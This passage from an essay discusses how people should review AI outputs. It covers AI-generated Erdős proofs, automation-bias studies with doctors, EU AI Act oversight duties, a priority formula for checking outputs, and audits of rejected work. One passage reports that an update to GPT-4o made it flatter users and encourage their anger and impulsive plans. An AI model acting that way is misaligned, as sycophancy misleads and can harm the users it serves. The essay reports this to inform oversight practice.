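Reviewing also takes time from people whose careers depend on publishing. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard later that month, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends curated repositories, reusable libraries of formal proofs and academic credit for work of this kind. But some of these changes may add to the burden on faculty for a while, according to the report.

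### From attempted to new

An earlier and smaller project shows how many outputs can drop out at each stage. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's work with Aletheia on Erdős problems. The full sequence can be set beside what is known about OpenAI's release:

| Stage | Gemini on Erdős problems | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|---|
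| Attempted | 700 | About 4,000 |
| Proposed | 212 that passed an automatic check | 372 families published |
| Correct as proofs of some statement | 63 of the 200 that people could grade clearly | About 42% of main results have Lean proofs |
| Answering the intended question | 13 | Not known |
| New, as far as anyone could tell | 5 | Not known |

Gemini also did the automatic check, and more than two-thirds of the solutions that passed it and that people could grade were wrong. Of the 63 correct proofs, 50 answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, usually because loose wording made the problem trivial. Lean can't detect this kind of mistake, so the most useful next check for OpenAI's formalized results is to compare each formal statement with the intended problem, which takes far less time than reading a proof.

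Applying the Gemini percentages to OpenAI's release would be wrong, because Erdős often stated problems briefly, and OpenAI used a newer model on problems from many fields. The order of the stages is still useful, because each stage needs a different kind of reviewer. A computer can check a proof, but a specialist has to say what the question meant, and someone who knows the older literature has to judge whether the answer is new.

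That last judgement can be wrong when earlier work is somewhere reviewers don't expect. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof of Erdős problem 397, and that the problem turned out to be a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A search of only research journals would have missed it.

### Dismissing a real signal

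An unreadable proof can be correct, so anyone who rejected OpenAI's whole release because of its writing would also reject about 156 results that have passed a computer check. Reviewers who know the figures above may still be tempted to ignore all of it. Bauerschmidt said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him, which would be a sensible way to treat email.

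A company can also disregard its own reviewers' concerns. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Results from automated tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it.

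OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. It concluded that it should have paid closer attention to the testers, and said that in future it would block a release because of such impressions even if the measurements looked good. Taking a few days to find out what the testers had noticed would have caused much less trouble than the release did, although most remarks as vague as theirs probably don't reveal a problem.

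Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others. All of the doctors had taken a course on using AI, so training alone did not stop the planted errors from lowering their scores.

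Experience helps reviewers somewhat in catching wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers graded about 20% of scans correctly and the most experienced about 46%. When the suggestion was correct, both groups graded about 80% correctly.

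Under-trust is harder to isolate. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that American doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored about 92%. The doctors with access apparently failed to use much of what the model could have contributed. But the researchers wrote a careful prompt when they tested the model alone, so part of the gap may come from how the doctors prompted it.

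In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap among members of the British public. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 35%. Some people left out important symptoms, and others received a correct suggestion but didn't act on it. A reviewer can therefore fail to use a good answer without deciding to distrust it.

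An overall accuracy score can hide whether a reviewer accepts wrong outputs or rejects right ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 outputs are right. A reviewer who accepts everything makes the right decision 90 times. A reviewer who catches five of the ten errors but rejects five good outputs also makes the right decision 90 times. Anyone supervising reviewers should record the share of wrong outputs they accept and the share of right outputs they reject.

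### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and some that form part of medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
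- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act explicitly warns overseers about trusting outputs too much, but not about trusting them too little. Overseers who rejected every surprising output would be using a power the law gives them, even if many of those outputs were right.

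These duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Proving theorems isn't one of the listed uses, so Article 14 would not have governed the October release. The article also doesn't specify how an overseer with a thousand anomalies to review should divide their time.

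### A rule for choosing what to check

Four quantities matter for that choice. Let $p$ be the chance that an output is real, $V$ its value if it is real and somebody follows it up, $H$ the harm if it is real and everybody ignores it, and $C$ the cost of checking it. $H$ counts only damage, such as injury to users, because the missed benefit is already in $V$. A simple priority score is then

$$\text{priority} = \frac{p\,(V + H)}{C}$$

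Reviewers work down from the highest score. If everything is measured in hours of reviewers' time, a score below 1 means that the check costs more than it is expected to return. These invented cases show how the rule works:

| Output | $p$ | $V$ | $H$ | $C$ | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' remark that a new model seems off | 10% | 0 | 2,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Lean-checked proof of a minor problem, with the statement still to compare | 95% | 20 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
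| Unformalized proof of a famous conjecture | 20% | 5,000 | 0 | 200 | 5 |
| Odd compound that ranked high in a single run | 1% | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The remark is probably a false alarm, but it comes first because investigating it takes little effort and ignoring a real problem could do serious damage. The famous conjecture has by far the highest value but comes third because checking it takes so long.

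A short first check can raise a proof's priority. Suppose a ten-hour check passes 90% of real proofs and 20% of false ones. A proof with a 20% chance of being real then has a 34% chance of passing, and reviewers start the 200-hour check only if it passes. The average review time falls from 200 hours to 78, while the expected value falls only from 1,000 to 900, so the priority rises from 5 to about 11.5. Reviewers should therefore usually give many outputs a short check before giving any of them a long one. How much each check raises the chance that an output is real depends on the base rate, as in the calculation for a single output.

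The same formula works for suspected errors. If a lemma has a 5% chance of being wrong, and an error would waste 40 hours of readers' time for each later manuscript that depends on it, a ten-hour check has a priority of 0.2 with one such manuscript and 2 with ten. OpenAI's sign error affected three manuscripts, so a list of which results depend on which would help reviewers decide which proofs to check first.

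All the numbers that go into the rule are guesses, so small differences between scores should not be taken seriously. In the table, the remark and the minor proof are effectively tied, but the remark and the compound stay in the same order even if one score is three times too high and the other three times too low. Where lives are at stake, a team may prefer to check everything above a fixed level of harm and use the rule only for the rest.

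### Auditing the rejected pile

If reviewers following this rule never check outputs with low scores, they can't learn that the scores were wrong. In the unit distance problem, for example, most mathematicians thought Erdős's conjecture was true, so they would have given a claimed counterexample a very low $p$ and perhaps never read it.

The remedy is to spend part of the reviewing time on a random sample of rejected outputs. Suppose a laboratory has rejected 10,000 compounds like the one in the table, each with an estimated 1% chance of being real, and audits 300 of them. If none of the 300 is real, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected compounds are, which still allows for up to 100 missed discoveries. If nine are real, the best estimate is 3%, or 300 of the 10,000, with a plausible range of about 140 to 560.

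Nine would be surprising, since the original estimate predicted three. At a rate of 3%, the compound's priority rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and checking more of the pile becomes worthwhile. Auditing 300 compounds at two hours each would take 600 hours, so a small team might start with 60 compounds and accept a less precise estimate.

Auditors should not know which outputs earlier reviewers rejected, because the knowledge could influence them. Mixing some accepted outputs into the sample hides which ones were rejected and lets auditors estimate how many wrong outputs were accepted. Including a few known discoveries would show whether the auditors can recognize one.

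Neither mathematics project has published an audit like this. Gemini's automatic check left 488 of the 700 Erdős problems without a candidate for people to grade, and the published counts don't show how many correct proofs the check rejected. OpenAI published nothing about its attempts on about 3,600 problems. A random sample of those attempts, graded by outside mathematicians, would show whether its model mostly failed on them, produced correct but minor results, or solved problems that nobody at the company recognized as important.
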